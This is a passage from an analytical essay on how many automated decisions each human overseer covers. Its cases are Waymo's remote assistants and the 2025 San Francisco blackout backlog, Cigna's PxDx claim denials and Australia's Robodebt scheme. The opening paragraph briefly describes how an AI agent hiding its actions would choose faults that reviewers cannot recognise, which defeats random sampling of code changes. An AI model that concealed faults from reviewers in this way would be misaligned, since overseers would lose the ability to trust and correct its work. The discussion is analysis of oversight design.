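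The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise the faults they see. If they notice only one in five, 300 clean checks show that the rate is below about 5%, not 1%. If they can't recognise a certain kind of fault at all, no number of checks can show how common it is. An agent trying to hide what it had done would aim for faults of this kind, and selecting changes at random wouldn't help, because the reviewer would read the bad change and still approve it.

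A sample also goes out of date, because it describes only the agents and tasks from which the company drew it. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Anthropic's employees start on harder problems as soon as a new model is available, so 300 clean checks from one month may be a poor guide to the next. The company would need a new sample after every such change, and would still be at risk while collecting it.

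Companies can make better use of the same review hours by choosing which changes to check according to risk. If 2% of the 100,000 changes affect payments, logins or customer data, reviewing all 2,000 for half an hour each would take 1,000 hours, or a little over half of one person's working year. Preset limits can prevent some damage even when nobody reads the code. For example, an agent can't delete the main database if it doesn't have permission to. Neither method covers a change that looked harmless to whoever listed the risky ones, and such changes are harder to foresee when agents touch many parts of a system at once.

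## Waymo: driverless cars per remote assistant

A driverless taxi that stops to wait for help can block a street, while an AI agent that stops to wait for an engineer rarely gets in anyone else's way. In February 2026, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had more than 3,000 driverless taxis in six American cities and about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time, or about 43 cars per assistant. The fleet and staffing figures come from Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), who had asked seven companies how people help their driverless vehicles.

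### What remote assistants do

Remote assistants answer questions from a car's software but do not drive the car. When the software encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to a shared pool of assistants. The question may be whether a passenger has left the car dirty or how to get around an obstacle. An assistant who is free and certified for that kind of question replies. Replies take seconds on average, and the software can reject them. Waymo told Markey that the software resolves the vast majority of its questions before anyone answers. Assistants do not monitor particular cars for problems, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026).

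Other companies give their remote staff more control over the car than Waymo does. Tesla's remote operators can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort. Specially trained Waymo staff can move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February they had done so only in training.

A wrong answer from a remote assistant can still cause a driving error. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a question about whether the bus's signals were on. According to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, an assistant in Michigan answered "No" and the car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

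An assistant advises one car for a few seconds and can't change how the fleet drives, so assistants don't count as decision-makers in the reach ratio. The number of cars per assistant measures how much human help is available to the fleet. Waymo's engineers and managers can change how the cars behave, and regulators can restrict where they drive.

### Counting cars, trips and miles

Waymo also reported more than 400,000 paid trips and 4 million driverless miles a week, which allows several other ratios.

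| Activity | Whole fleet | Per assistant on duty |
|---|---|---|
| Cars owned | 3,000 | 43 |
| Cars moving at once, if they average 15 miles per hour | 1,590 | 23 |
| Paid trips started each hour | 2,380 | 34 |
| Miles driven each hour | 23,800 | 340 |

The second row is probably closer to the assistants' workload than the first, because a parked car rarely needs advice, but it depends on a guess about speed. Every row except the first is an average over the week, so they understate the load on a Saturday night.

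The denominator is uncertain too. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes about 294 employees working 40 hours a week, and counting all of them gives only about 10 cars per assistant.

Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars by October 2026, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). If it still had 70 assistants on duty, that would be 57 cars per assistant. With 20,000 cars, the ratio would rise to 286, and Waymo would need 467 assistants on duty to bring it back to 43. The company expects to need fewer because software improvements have reduced requests per mile.

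Outsiders can't check this because all seven companies refused to disclose how often assistants step in, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office. Waymo also treats its ratios of operators to vehicles as confidential, even though its letter contains the two numbers needed to calculate the average. Presumably Waymo is protecting the ratios it uses to plan staffing, which would vary by city and hour and be much more informative than the average.

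### How many robots one person can serve

Robotics researchers estimate this with the fan-out formula. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time (NT), which is how long it can work acceptably without attention. If each intervention takes an interaction time (IT), then

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

A robot that works alone for nine minutes and then needs a minute of help takes up a tenth of a person's time, so one person can serve ten such robots. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood calculated this number by dividing activity time by interaction time. If activity time runs from the start of one intervention to the start of the next, it is ten minutes here, and dividing it by the one minute of interaction gives ten robots without adding one. Garicano's formula for the number of workers a manager can supervise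 has the same form.

Olsen and Wood also ran experiments in which people directed simulated robots in a search task. The benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight per person, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), though Olsen and Wood expected the limit to depend heavily on the task. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) reports a limit of eight to twelve in other experiments.

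A more recent study, *FleetScape* (2026), used fan-out to choose how many drones to give each pilot. In preliminary studies, each drone needed attention about once every 263 seconds, and a manual takeover took about 38 seconds, including five seconds to understand the situation. If every intervention took that long, one pilot could serve about seven drones. Launching a drone or changing its route took a different amount of time, and the researchers chose fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones.

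Waymo's 43 cars per assistant is far above these numbers, but a taxi on a familiar street may need help much less often. If each answer takes a minute, an assistant can serve 43 cars as long as each car sends a request no more than once every 43 minutes. If each answer takes ten seconds, each car can send a request about every seven minutes.

These calculations use average times, so they don't show what happens when many robots need help at once. Crandall and Cummings (2007) limited their model to teams whose robots perform independent tasks.

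### When many cars need help at once

Suppose each of Waymo's 3,000 cars sends one request an hour and each answer takes one minute. The request rate and answer time are invented. Each assistant could then handle up to 60 cars (a fan-out of 60), so 50 assistants could just about do the work. On average, 50 of the 70 assistants would be busy. If the cars run into problems independently of one another, the standard queueing formula implies that only about one request in 200 would have to wait for a free assistant.

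Now suppose that a power cut quadruples the number of requests, and that cars stop while they wait. At first, 200 requests arrive each minute and the assistants answer 70, so the backlog grows by 130 a minute. Growth slows as the backlog builds, because a waiting car doesn't send another request. Nearly 1,000 cars are standing still after ten minutes, and the number eventually levels off at about 1,950, including those being helped. By then, each request takes about 28 minutes.

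The table gives the same calculation for other increases, assuming that the surge lasts long enough for the queue to level off.

| Requests per car | Assistants needed to keep up | Cars standing still with 70 assistants | Cars per assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 an hour | 50 | About 50 | 43 |
| 2 an hour | 100 | 900 | 43 |
| 4 an hour | 200 | 1,950 | 43 |
| 10 an hour | 500 | 2,580 | 43 |

Every row has the same ratio of cars to assistants, but the share of the fleet standing still ranges from under 2% to 86%. An average ratio doesn't reflect this difference because it doesn't depend on when the cars need help. Once the queue in the third row has built up, the 70 assistants need about another 55 minutes to clear it, even if requests drop back to one an hour.

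Hiring for the worst case would be expensive, because a company that kept 200 assistants on duty would have about 150 of them idle on an ordinary day. It could instead take cars off the road, since 70 assistants can keep up with about 1,100 cars that each send four requests an hour. About 1,900 cars would stand still whether or not the company acted early, but by acting early it could park them at the kerb instead of leaving them in the middle of intersections.

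Waymo's competitor Zoox told Markey that it tracks how busy its assistants are and will reduce the number of available robotaxis if necessary. This kind of rule protects the city better than a fixed ratio because it responds to demand for help.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo acknowledged in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that a spike in these requests created a backlog and that the delays added to congestion.

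Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its taxi service. Some traffic signals had failed by noon, but the cars handled them without notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 PM, requests rose well above usual and assistants took longer to reply. Some cars stayed at dark intersections waiting for replies. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 PM.

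Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a stop from which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo disputes that help was necessary every time, and some of the stops had ordinary causes such as heavy traffic. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of the stops. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, puts the number of stalled robotaxis at over 1,500, but that figure seems to count stops rather than cars. It also reports at least 63 cases in which somebody had to retrieve a car by hand.

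Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, or about 11 a minute over the 11 hours. If each crossing had needed a minute of an assistant's time, the crossings would have occupied only about 11 assistants on average. The overload must have come from requests bunching together, answers that took much longer than a minute, or a shortage of assistants with the right certification. Assistants can only answer questions they're certified for, so the number available for one kind of problem may be well below 70.

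A lower average ratio might not have helped either. If Waymo had 70 assistants on duty that day and all had dealt only with those 829 cars, each would have had about 12, which is within the range people managed in some of the robot experiments.

Waymo told the regulator that it could not speculate about first responders' experience with its cars that day, and that it knew of two cars they had moved by hand. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) contains the city's records:

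- Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, which took 2 hours and 36 minutes in total. One staff member was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold.
- A disabled Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late.
- Waymo cars got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation.
- Stopped Waymo cars blocked seven public transit vehicles, one of them for 41 minutes.

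The first of the blocked fire engines reached the substation at about 2:20 PM, well before the surge in requests, so the backlog can't have caused every problem. But most reports from the public came between 6 and 8 PM, after Waymo had suspended the service, which stopped new rides but didn't immediately clear the cars already on the street.

When assistants can't free a car, someone has to go and move it, and several times that day a firefighter or police officer did. The fire department received 801 calls in 24 hours, 58% more than average, and emergency dispatchers received about 40% more. A backup that works well for one stranded car can fail in a disaster because many people need it at once.

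Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the disruption looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He seems right about the evening as a whole, since managers could have withdrawn the cars sooner. But Waymo's later changes to the software imply that it also contributed, by generating so many requests.

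Some of the robotaxis also blocked one another. In a post for Stanford CIS, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith notes that clearing such a jam may mean moving particular cars first, which is hard if remote assistance treats each car separately. Answering requests in the order they arrive could waste time on cars that can't move yet. Crandall and Cummings's assumption that tasks are independent therefore fails when the assistants are busiest. After the power cut, Cummings said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators need to govern how robotaxi companies use remote help.

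### Sending fewer questions

Waymo's main remedies reduce the need for assistants. Staff can now mark an area as having a blackout, which gives cars there more context and lets them cross intersections with dark signals with fewer requests. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also triggers an internal alert. In the invented example, nearly 1,000 cars are stuck within ten minutes, so an early alert could help more than a few dozen extra assistants.

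Waymo said that it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when it first deployed its cars, and that it was adapting them to its present scale. With fewer requests, each assistant can serve more cars without longer waits, but people no longer check some of the software's decisions. If the software is usually right about dark traffic signals, the change is worthwhile, because a car stuck in an intersection is also dangerous. If it isn't, the fleet will make more mistakes even though its assistants appear less overworked.

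Some human control also moves from the assistants to whoever marks the blackout area. That person can change how hundreds of cars behave with one decision, much as the author of a voting guideline can affect votes at thousands of companies. Marking the area is far quicker than confirming each crossing, but a mistake in drawing it could affect every car in it.

City officials want more than these changes, and SFMTA asked the state to make robotaxi companies prepare emergency plans and test them with local agencies, with requirements that increase with fleet size. Waymo told the regulator that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issues that new rules should address. It apologised for the disruption at a city hearing in March 2026 but declined to say when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

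### The freeway ban

On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and that one had tried to pass a police traffic break, in which officers slow or hold back traffic. Within a week, Waymo paused freeway driving nationwide. It had offered freeway rides in five areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

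More assistants would probably have prevented few of these incidents. Waymo's assistants respond to requests and don't monitor the cars, so they can't correct a car that enters a construction zone without requesting help. Fan-out doesn't account for such mistakes, just as Garicano's formula doesn't account for AI agents that don't know when to ask for help.

The cars also share their software. A person who misreads a row of traffic cones endangers one car, but a fault in Waymo's software could lead any of its 4,000 cars to make the same mistake in similar conditions. Many cars could therefore fail together without creating a queue.

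The ban is nevertheless good evidence that people could still stop the fleet. Officials changed one permit, and Waymo withdrew its cars from freeways even in states where the order did not apply. This was the company's second freeway halt of the year, and the first intervention had not fixed the underlying problem. The system depends on somebody noticing dangerous driving and acting before it causes a serious crash.

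### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars have a good safety record despite these failures. In February 2026 the company reported that over 127 million miles they had been in 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. By June they had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver, and Waymo's later analysis found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in November 2026. The second figure includes minor injuries, so the lower percentage doesn't mean the cars became less safe.

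Waymo did both analyses itself, but the differences are large enough that moderate errors in the comparison wouldn't reverse them. The evidence on deaths is weaker because so few are expected. Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so ordinary driving over 270 million miles would involve only about three deaths. With numbers that small, a company could have none or six partly by luck.

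The crash record reflects the software more than the remote assistants. Waymo doesn't intend the assistants to prevent collisions. A car at 30 miles per hour travels 440 feet in ten seconds, so an assistant who takes that long to reply can't help it avoid a pedestrian. The crash rate could therefore be low even with very few assistants.

Crash statistics also leave out much of the harm from the power cut. A stopped car that delays an ambulance doesn't count as a crash, even if the patient dies as a result. To weigh the benefits against the harms, a city would need to know how often the cars delay emergency services, how long the delays last and how quickly both increase as the fleet grows. San Francisco has asked for detailed data on stops, but Waymo has treated most of it as confidential.

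The crash record is strong evidence that a fleet with 43 cars per assistant can be safer than human drivers on ordinary days. It is much weaker evidence about how the fleet would perform in a major earthquake, which San Francisco already plans for and which could block roads, start fires and damage the mobile network at the same time. If Waymo's cars lose contact with the assistants, they can look for a safe place to pull over. However many assistants were on duty, the cars would have to do this without human advice, perhaps on streets full of debris and fire engines.

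## Cigna: insurance claims denied per doctor

Doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, rejected claims almost instantly. One of them, Cheryl Dopke, rejected roughly 60,000 in a single month in early 2022. ProPublica and the Capitol Forum, two news organisations, found the figure in internal records and published it in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023). Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer can reject it on medical grounds, and each of Dopke's rejections formally counted as such a review.

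### How PxDx worked

Rejecting a claim used to involve a nurse and a doctor and could cost Cigna a few hundred dollars, so the company simply paid many small bills. In 2010 it hired Alan Muney, a former paediatrician, to find savings. His team listed the diagnoses that justified each of a number of tests and treatments. Cigna called the system PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". It works in six steps:

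1. A clinic treats a patient and bills Cigna, using one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis.
2. Software checks whether the diagnosis is on Cigna's list for that procedure.
3. If it is, Cigna pays automatically.
4. If it isn't, the software sends the claim to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims.
5. The medical director signs off on the denial, and Cigna sends a letter refusing to pay.
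6. The clinic can resubmit the claim with a different diagnosis code, or the patient can appeal.

The two sides disagree about the fifth step. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed denials in batches without seeing any patient records, and one said that signing 50 took about ten seconds. The *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) is a court filing in which each side summarised its case. In it, Cigna said that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim, but its description doesn't mention the patient's medical records.

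A patient's records can affect whether a claim is paid. In 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had a $350 vitamin D blood test because of bone pain. The test found a deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay, in a letter that Dopke signed. Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer who had read his file found that the test was justified.

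### What the doctors' time adds up to

ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. The table compares this with slower reviews, assuming that a full-time doctor works 300 hours in two months.

| Time per claim | Hours for 300,000 denials | Full-time doctors needed |
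|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 | 0.3 |
| 1 minute | 5,000 | 17 |
| 5 minutes | 25,000 | 83 |
| 15 minutes | 75,000 | 250 |

If a proper review takes five minutes, review coverage was 0.4%. Some claims may have been reviewed carefully, but in 100 hours the doctors could have given five minutes each to at most 1,200 claims, and only by spending no time on the other 298,800.

Cigna told the court that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate, but the number of denials per doctor leads to much the same conclusion. Dopke rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. If she had worked full-time on nothing else, she would have had 8.9 seconds for each, or 3% of five minutes. That is enough time to read 37 words at the reading speed used in Anthropic's study of its agents' output.

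Over two months, two other medical directors, Richard Capek and Paul Rossi, handled more than 80,000 and 63,000 denials respectively. With Dopke's, that makes at least 264,000, so the three doctors may have signed nearly nine tenths of the total. ProPublica took these numbers from a spreadsheet that Cigna used to track its doctors' monthly output. Former Cigna doctors said the numbers represented denials, and Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about them.

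The five-minute figure is an assumption that Cigna could reasonably dispute. Software can compare a code with a list more reliably than a tired doctor can, so a few seconds may be enough if the doctor only has to confirm the mismatch. But a doctor who does only that adds almost nothing, because a doctor is useful for noticing a patient whom the list doesn't fit, and that usually takes some knowledge of the patient.

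### Who decided what Cigna would pay for

Denials per doctor is a poor reach ratio for Cigna because the doctors who signed them had so little influence over the outcome. Muney told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse really reviewed PxDx denials. The people who wrote the list had far more influence, as do the people who write BlackRock's voting guidelines over shareholder votes.

In 2014, for example, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. At the time, it paid for every such test without review. In a presentation, the company estimated that the change would cause more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save roughly $2.4 million, but would also "create a negative customer experience". Cigna added the test, so whoever approved the change decided more claims in one meeting than most doctors could properly review in a year.

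The expected saving was about $135 per denial. A traditional review would have cost $200 per claim, so the change made financial sense only if Cigna reviewed the denials more cheaply. If a medical director costs $250,000 a year (a guess), a five-minute check would have cost about $12. Obtaining and reading a patient's records would cost considerably more, which is probably why Muney called manual review of each rejection an "administrative hassle".

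Cigna's managers controlled PxDx, since they chose the list and could have changed it or switched the software off. They removed most of the judgement from applying the list to patients but kept a doctor's signature. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised welfare debts automatically, removed human checks more openly.

### Cigna's reply

Cigna (2023) defended PxDx in a press release in July 2023, three days after patients sued it in California. A longer statement on Cigna's website makes eight points:

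- PxDx is a simple process that speeds up payment to doctors. A clinic can resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code, and Cigna will then pay it automatically.
- Nobody goes without care, because the review happens after treatment.
- The process covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D tests. More than 200 diagnoses justify a vitamin D test.
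- Cigna automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx. The denials are less than 1% of all its claims.
- Most patients pay nothing extra after a denial, because doctors in Cigna's network should not bill them for it.
- The software sorts claims by matching codes and does not use algorithms, artificial intelligence or machine learning.
- Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, uses a similar process, as do other insurers.
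- Savings go to Cigna's clients, such as employers, and medical directors have no incentive to deny claims.

If the 94% figure held in early 2022, 300,000 denials imply that about 5 million claims went through PxDx in two months, and that Cigna paid 4.7 million of them without human review. It makes sense to require a doctor only for denials, because a wrong denial can leave a patient with the bill, while a wrong approval costs the health plan a few hundred dollars.

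Cigna's other points are weaker. PxDx can't have sped up payment for the nerve test by much, since Cigna was already paying every claim without review. ProPublica notes that the Medicare system rejects claims for wrong codes but not on medical grounds. The savings may well go to employers that pay their own staff's medical bills, but Muney was certain that PxDx had also helped Cigna's profits. A fixed procedure for comparing codes is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, although Cigna (2025) denied this in court too.

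Cigna is probably right that PxDx involves no AI. This makes the case more useful for judging the reach ratio, because a lookup table was enough to put 60,000 decisions a month under one doctor's name. A more capable system could extend this arrangement to claims that a simple list can't settle.

### What appeals can and can't correct

Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial, which limits how far appeals could make up for a careless first review. Many of the bills were for a few hundred dollars, and former employees said the company knew that patients often pay such bills to avoid the trouble of appealing.

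Members of Congress also asked about appeals. In a letter that ProPublica reported, Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers noted that about 80% of one group of Cigna's denials of requests for approval before treatment had been overturned. She argued that if PxDx denials, which are a different kind of decision, were overturned at a similar rate, it would suggest patients were paying for care that their insurance should cover.

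The success rate on appeal may not hold for all denials, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Suppose patients appealed 5% of the 300,000 denials and won 80% of the time. Cigna would reverse 12,000 denials, or 4% of the total. Nobody would have reviewed the 285,000 denials that weren't appealed, so the true share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 4% to 99%.

A random sample would narrow this range quickly. Independent doctors could review 300 randomly chosen denials in 150 hours, at half an hour each. If they found that 10% were wrong, the true rate would probably be between about 7% and 13%. Wrong denials at anything like this rate would be easy to detect by sampling, unlike the faults in computer code that are too rare to find that way.

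### The lawsuits

The California suit, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, is a proposed class action. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California found in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that three of the six named patients could not sue over PxDx because it had not handled their claims. Cigna had submitted a sworn statement that every PxDx denial generates a separate letter and that these patients had received none, and the patients offered no evidence against it.

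According to Cigna's summary, the judge also dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the patients could not identify anything in their plans that required Cigna to cover their tests or prohibited a system like PxDx. But two claims survived. One alleges that Cigna broke its duty under federal law to follow the plans' terms, which called for a medical director to decide what was medically necessary. The other relies on California's law against unfair business practices.

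Cigna argued that it met the plans' requirement because its doctors were the ones using the algorithm. The judge was not persuaded, Courthouse News reported. The judge's response matters to any company that relies on a human signature, but it is not a finding that Cigna broke the law. At this stage a judge generally takes the patients' allegations as true and asks whether they would amount to a violation.

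One of the three patients who could still sue over PxDx left the case on 12 August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving two named patients. Later that month, the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) reported that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Both sides asked the court to let the patients file their argument for a class action by 29 October 2026, with the last reply due in March 2027. The court had earlier set a trial for 30 November 2027. A similar suit in Connecticut, *Snyder v. Cigna*, shares documents and witnesses with this one.

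### What the law asks of the reviewer

Some people at Cigna had doubts about PxDx early on. A former executive who helped devise it told ProPublica that they thought it might fall into a "legal gray zone", but the company's lawyers approved it. Maryland's insurance regulator said that medical directors who rubber-stamped the software's output would have difficulty complying with state law.

California already allowed only a qualified clinician to deny a claim as medically unnecessary. *California SB 1120* (2024) now requires the clinician to review and consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's medical history "as applicable", and the patient's individual circumstances. Under the law, software may not deny care on medical grounds or replace the clinician's decision. The law took effect on 1 January 2025, according to Fenwick's *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health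 Plan Utilization Review*.

The law covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so Cigna would not avoid it by arguing about whether PxDx is an algorithm. It also covers reviews after treatment. A medical director who sees only codes would struggle to meet the standard, though an insurer could argue that a patient's history isn't "applicable" to a routine blood test. State inspectors can audit the software and might be able to tell from its logs how long each doctor spent on a claim.

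Since May 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has given people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Under official guidance, a company can't avoid this rule by adding a token human review. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant data. A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds would very probably fail that test.

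The EU's AI Act sets stricter requirements for the system's design, but only for high-risk uses. People who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The organisation using the system must give them the necessary training, authority and support.

These duties apply to uses such as pricing health insurance from December 2027. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not clearly include a private insurer's refusal to pay a bill. Its definition of AI also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so PxDx would probably fall outside the Act altogether. Cigna's claim that it doesn't use AI could therefore matter in Europe, unlike in California.

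None of these laws sets a minimum time per decision or a maximum caseload per reviewer. California's rules give health plans at most five business days for most decisions before or during treatment, 72 hours for urgent ones and 30 days for reviews afterwards. These deadlines protect patients from delay, but they can also shorten reviews. If an insurer has 150,000 denials to review each month and ten doctors working 150 hours each, it can meet a 30-day deadline only if the doctors spend an average of at most 36 seconds on each denial.

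### Testing whether reviewers catch mistakes

A legal minimum of five minutes would be easy to evade, since a doctor could open a file, do something else and then click. The research on patent examiners suggests that time affects the quality of review. But seconds per decision can only show that a review was too fast to be done properly, not that a slower one was done well.

An insurer or regulator could directly measure how well doctors catch wrong denials by adding some that it knows to be wrong to the ordinary batches. A doctor who stopped 190 out of 200 of these over a year would be exercising real control, even if they worked quickly, while a doctor who approved all 200 would be exercising none. Airports test their X-ray screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into scans of real luggage.

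## Robodebt: welfare debts raised per official

Australia's Robodebt scheme sent many people demands for money that no official had examined, whereas Cigna's denials still carried a doctor's signature. The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*. It was meant to recover welfare payments from people who had understated their earnings, but it also charged many people who owed nothing. All sums below are in Australian dollars.

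A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel people to give evidence, investigated the scheme in 2022 and 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the Commission's overview, which explains how the scheme worked and why it lasted so long.

### How averaging created false debts

Australian welfare benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. People on benefits reported their earnings to the Department of Human Services, which ran the payments agency Centrelink. Employers reported wages to the tax office, but often gave only a total for the year. Robodebt combined the two sources as follows:

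1. Software compared the employer's total with the earnings the person had reported.
2. If the figures differed, the department sent a letter telling the person to explain the difference online.
3. If the person didn't reply, or simply agreed that the total was right, the software spread it evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had given.
4. The software recalculated the person's benefits from these averages and treated any excess payment as a debt.
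5. The department demanded the money, often with a 10% penalty. It could deduct the debt from current benefits, take the person's tax refund or send debt collectors.

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Under a simplified version of the real rules, the benefit is $550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar she earns above $150. Her employer reports $26,000 for the whole year, which averages $1,000 a fortnight.

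| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each fortnight on benefits | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | $550 | $125 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $7,150 | $1,625 |
| Benefit paid over 13 fortnights | $7,150 | $7,150 |
| Debt | $0 | $5,525 |

With the penalty, the department would demand about $6,078 from someone who had reported her income correctly and owed nothing.

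If she had earned $1,000 every fortnight, averaging would have given the right answer. But people tend to claim benefits when their earnings are low, so their average for the year is often higher than what they earned while on benefits. The errors therefore didn't cancel out, although averaging worked in some people's favour.

As acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, Richard Glenn investigated complaints about government agencies. His report *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) describes the case of a woman he calls Ms C, who had studied and worked casually for several employers in 2013. In 2016 the system calculated that she owed $4,386.09. One employer had closed and another had archived its records, but she eventually found enough payslips and other evidence for the department to reduce the debt to $507.55.

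Under the old process, an official could require an employer to supply the missing details. Under Robodebt, recipients had to supply them, sometimes for wages from five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Staff also left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online.

In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of recipients contacted the department, so it had reason to expect that it would decide most cases by averaging. By 27 January 2017, it had used averages to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

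### From 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 a week

Before Robodebt, the comparison with tax data found about 300,000 discrepancies a year. The department ranked them by risk and had compliance officers investigate roughly the top 20,000. According to the Australian Senate, automation raised this yearly workload to about 20,000 notices a week. The table compares that peak with other measures of the caseload. Its last row uses review totals from the Australian Government's response to the Royal Commission.

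| Period | Reviews per year | Multiple of the old caseload |
|---|---|---|
| Before Robodebt | 20,000 | 1 |
| First year, with staff applying the new method by hand | 100,000 | 5 |
| Planned for the year to June 2017 | 783,000 | 39 |
| Peak of 20,000 notices a week, if sustained for a year | 1,040,000 | 52 |
| Average over the whole scheme | About 260,000 | 13 |

The often-quoted weekly figure therefore greatly overstates the usual pace. The department carried out about 1.15 million reviews in all, and not every review led to a debt.

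With the same number of compliance officers, reviews per officer would have risen by the multiples in the last column. If a manual review took ten hours and an officer worked 1,800 hours a year, the old caseload would have needed about 111 officers, with 180 cases each. Under the plan for 2016–17, each of those officers would have had about 7,000 cases and about 15 minutes per case. Reviewing all of these cases manually, at ten hours each, would have taken 4,350 officers.

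The average of fifteen minutes is far longer than Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on a denial, but few people would have received it. The predicted savings depended on software handling most cases without an official, so that officers could deal with the people who got in touch.

In practice the department couldn't manage with so few people. The online system worked badly, and the department had to hire many workers on short contracts or through labour hire firms to handle enquiries. This lowered the number of debts per official, but the new workers had no power to change the averaging rule. A falling ratio in 2017 would have been a sign that the scheme was failing, because the department needed the extra workers to answer people who kept calling about debts they couldn't understand.

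Under the old process, officers examined only about 7% of discrepancies. These were the cases most likely to involve large overpayments, and the Royal Commission thought that reviewing them had probably already recovered most of the money, so reviewing 39 times as many cases was unlikely to recover 39 times as much.

### What the scheme cost

The government expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years. According to The Greens' *Robodebt*, the Royal Commission instead put the scheme's net cost at $565 million.

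In 2020 the government agreed to refund $746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of almost $2,000 each, and to cancel debts totalling $1.751 billion. Estimates of the number of people affected are higher because many never repaid anything. The Greens estimate 453,000, while the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims.

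The government settled a first class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to begin, for $112 million in compensation on top of the refunds. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another $475 million. A court approved that settlement in June 2026, and SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) put the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion.

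Parliament passed a law in September 2026 to help people keep this compensation (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). About 125,000 people will be able to receive payments without paying tax on them or losing benefits, according to *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* (AAP News). The company that financed the case is still contesting its share (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026).

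Refunds couldn't undo all the harm. In January 2017 Ms C emailed the Minister for Social Services to say that she had lost her job because of the stress and had been having suicidal thoughts. SBS News reports that the scheme was linked to several suicides.

### Why warnings didn't stop it

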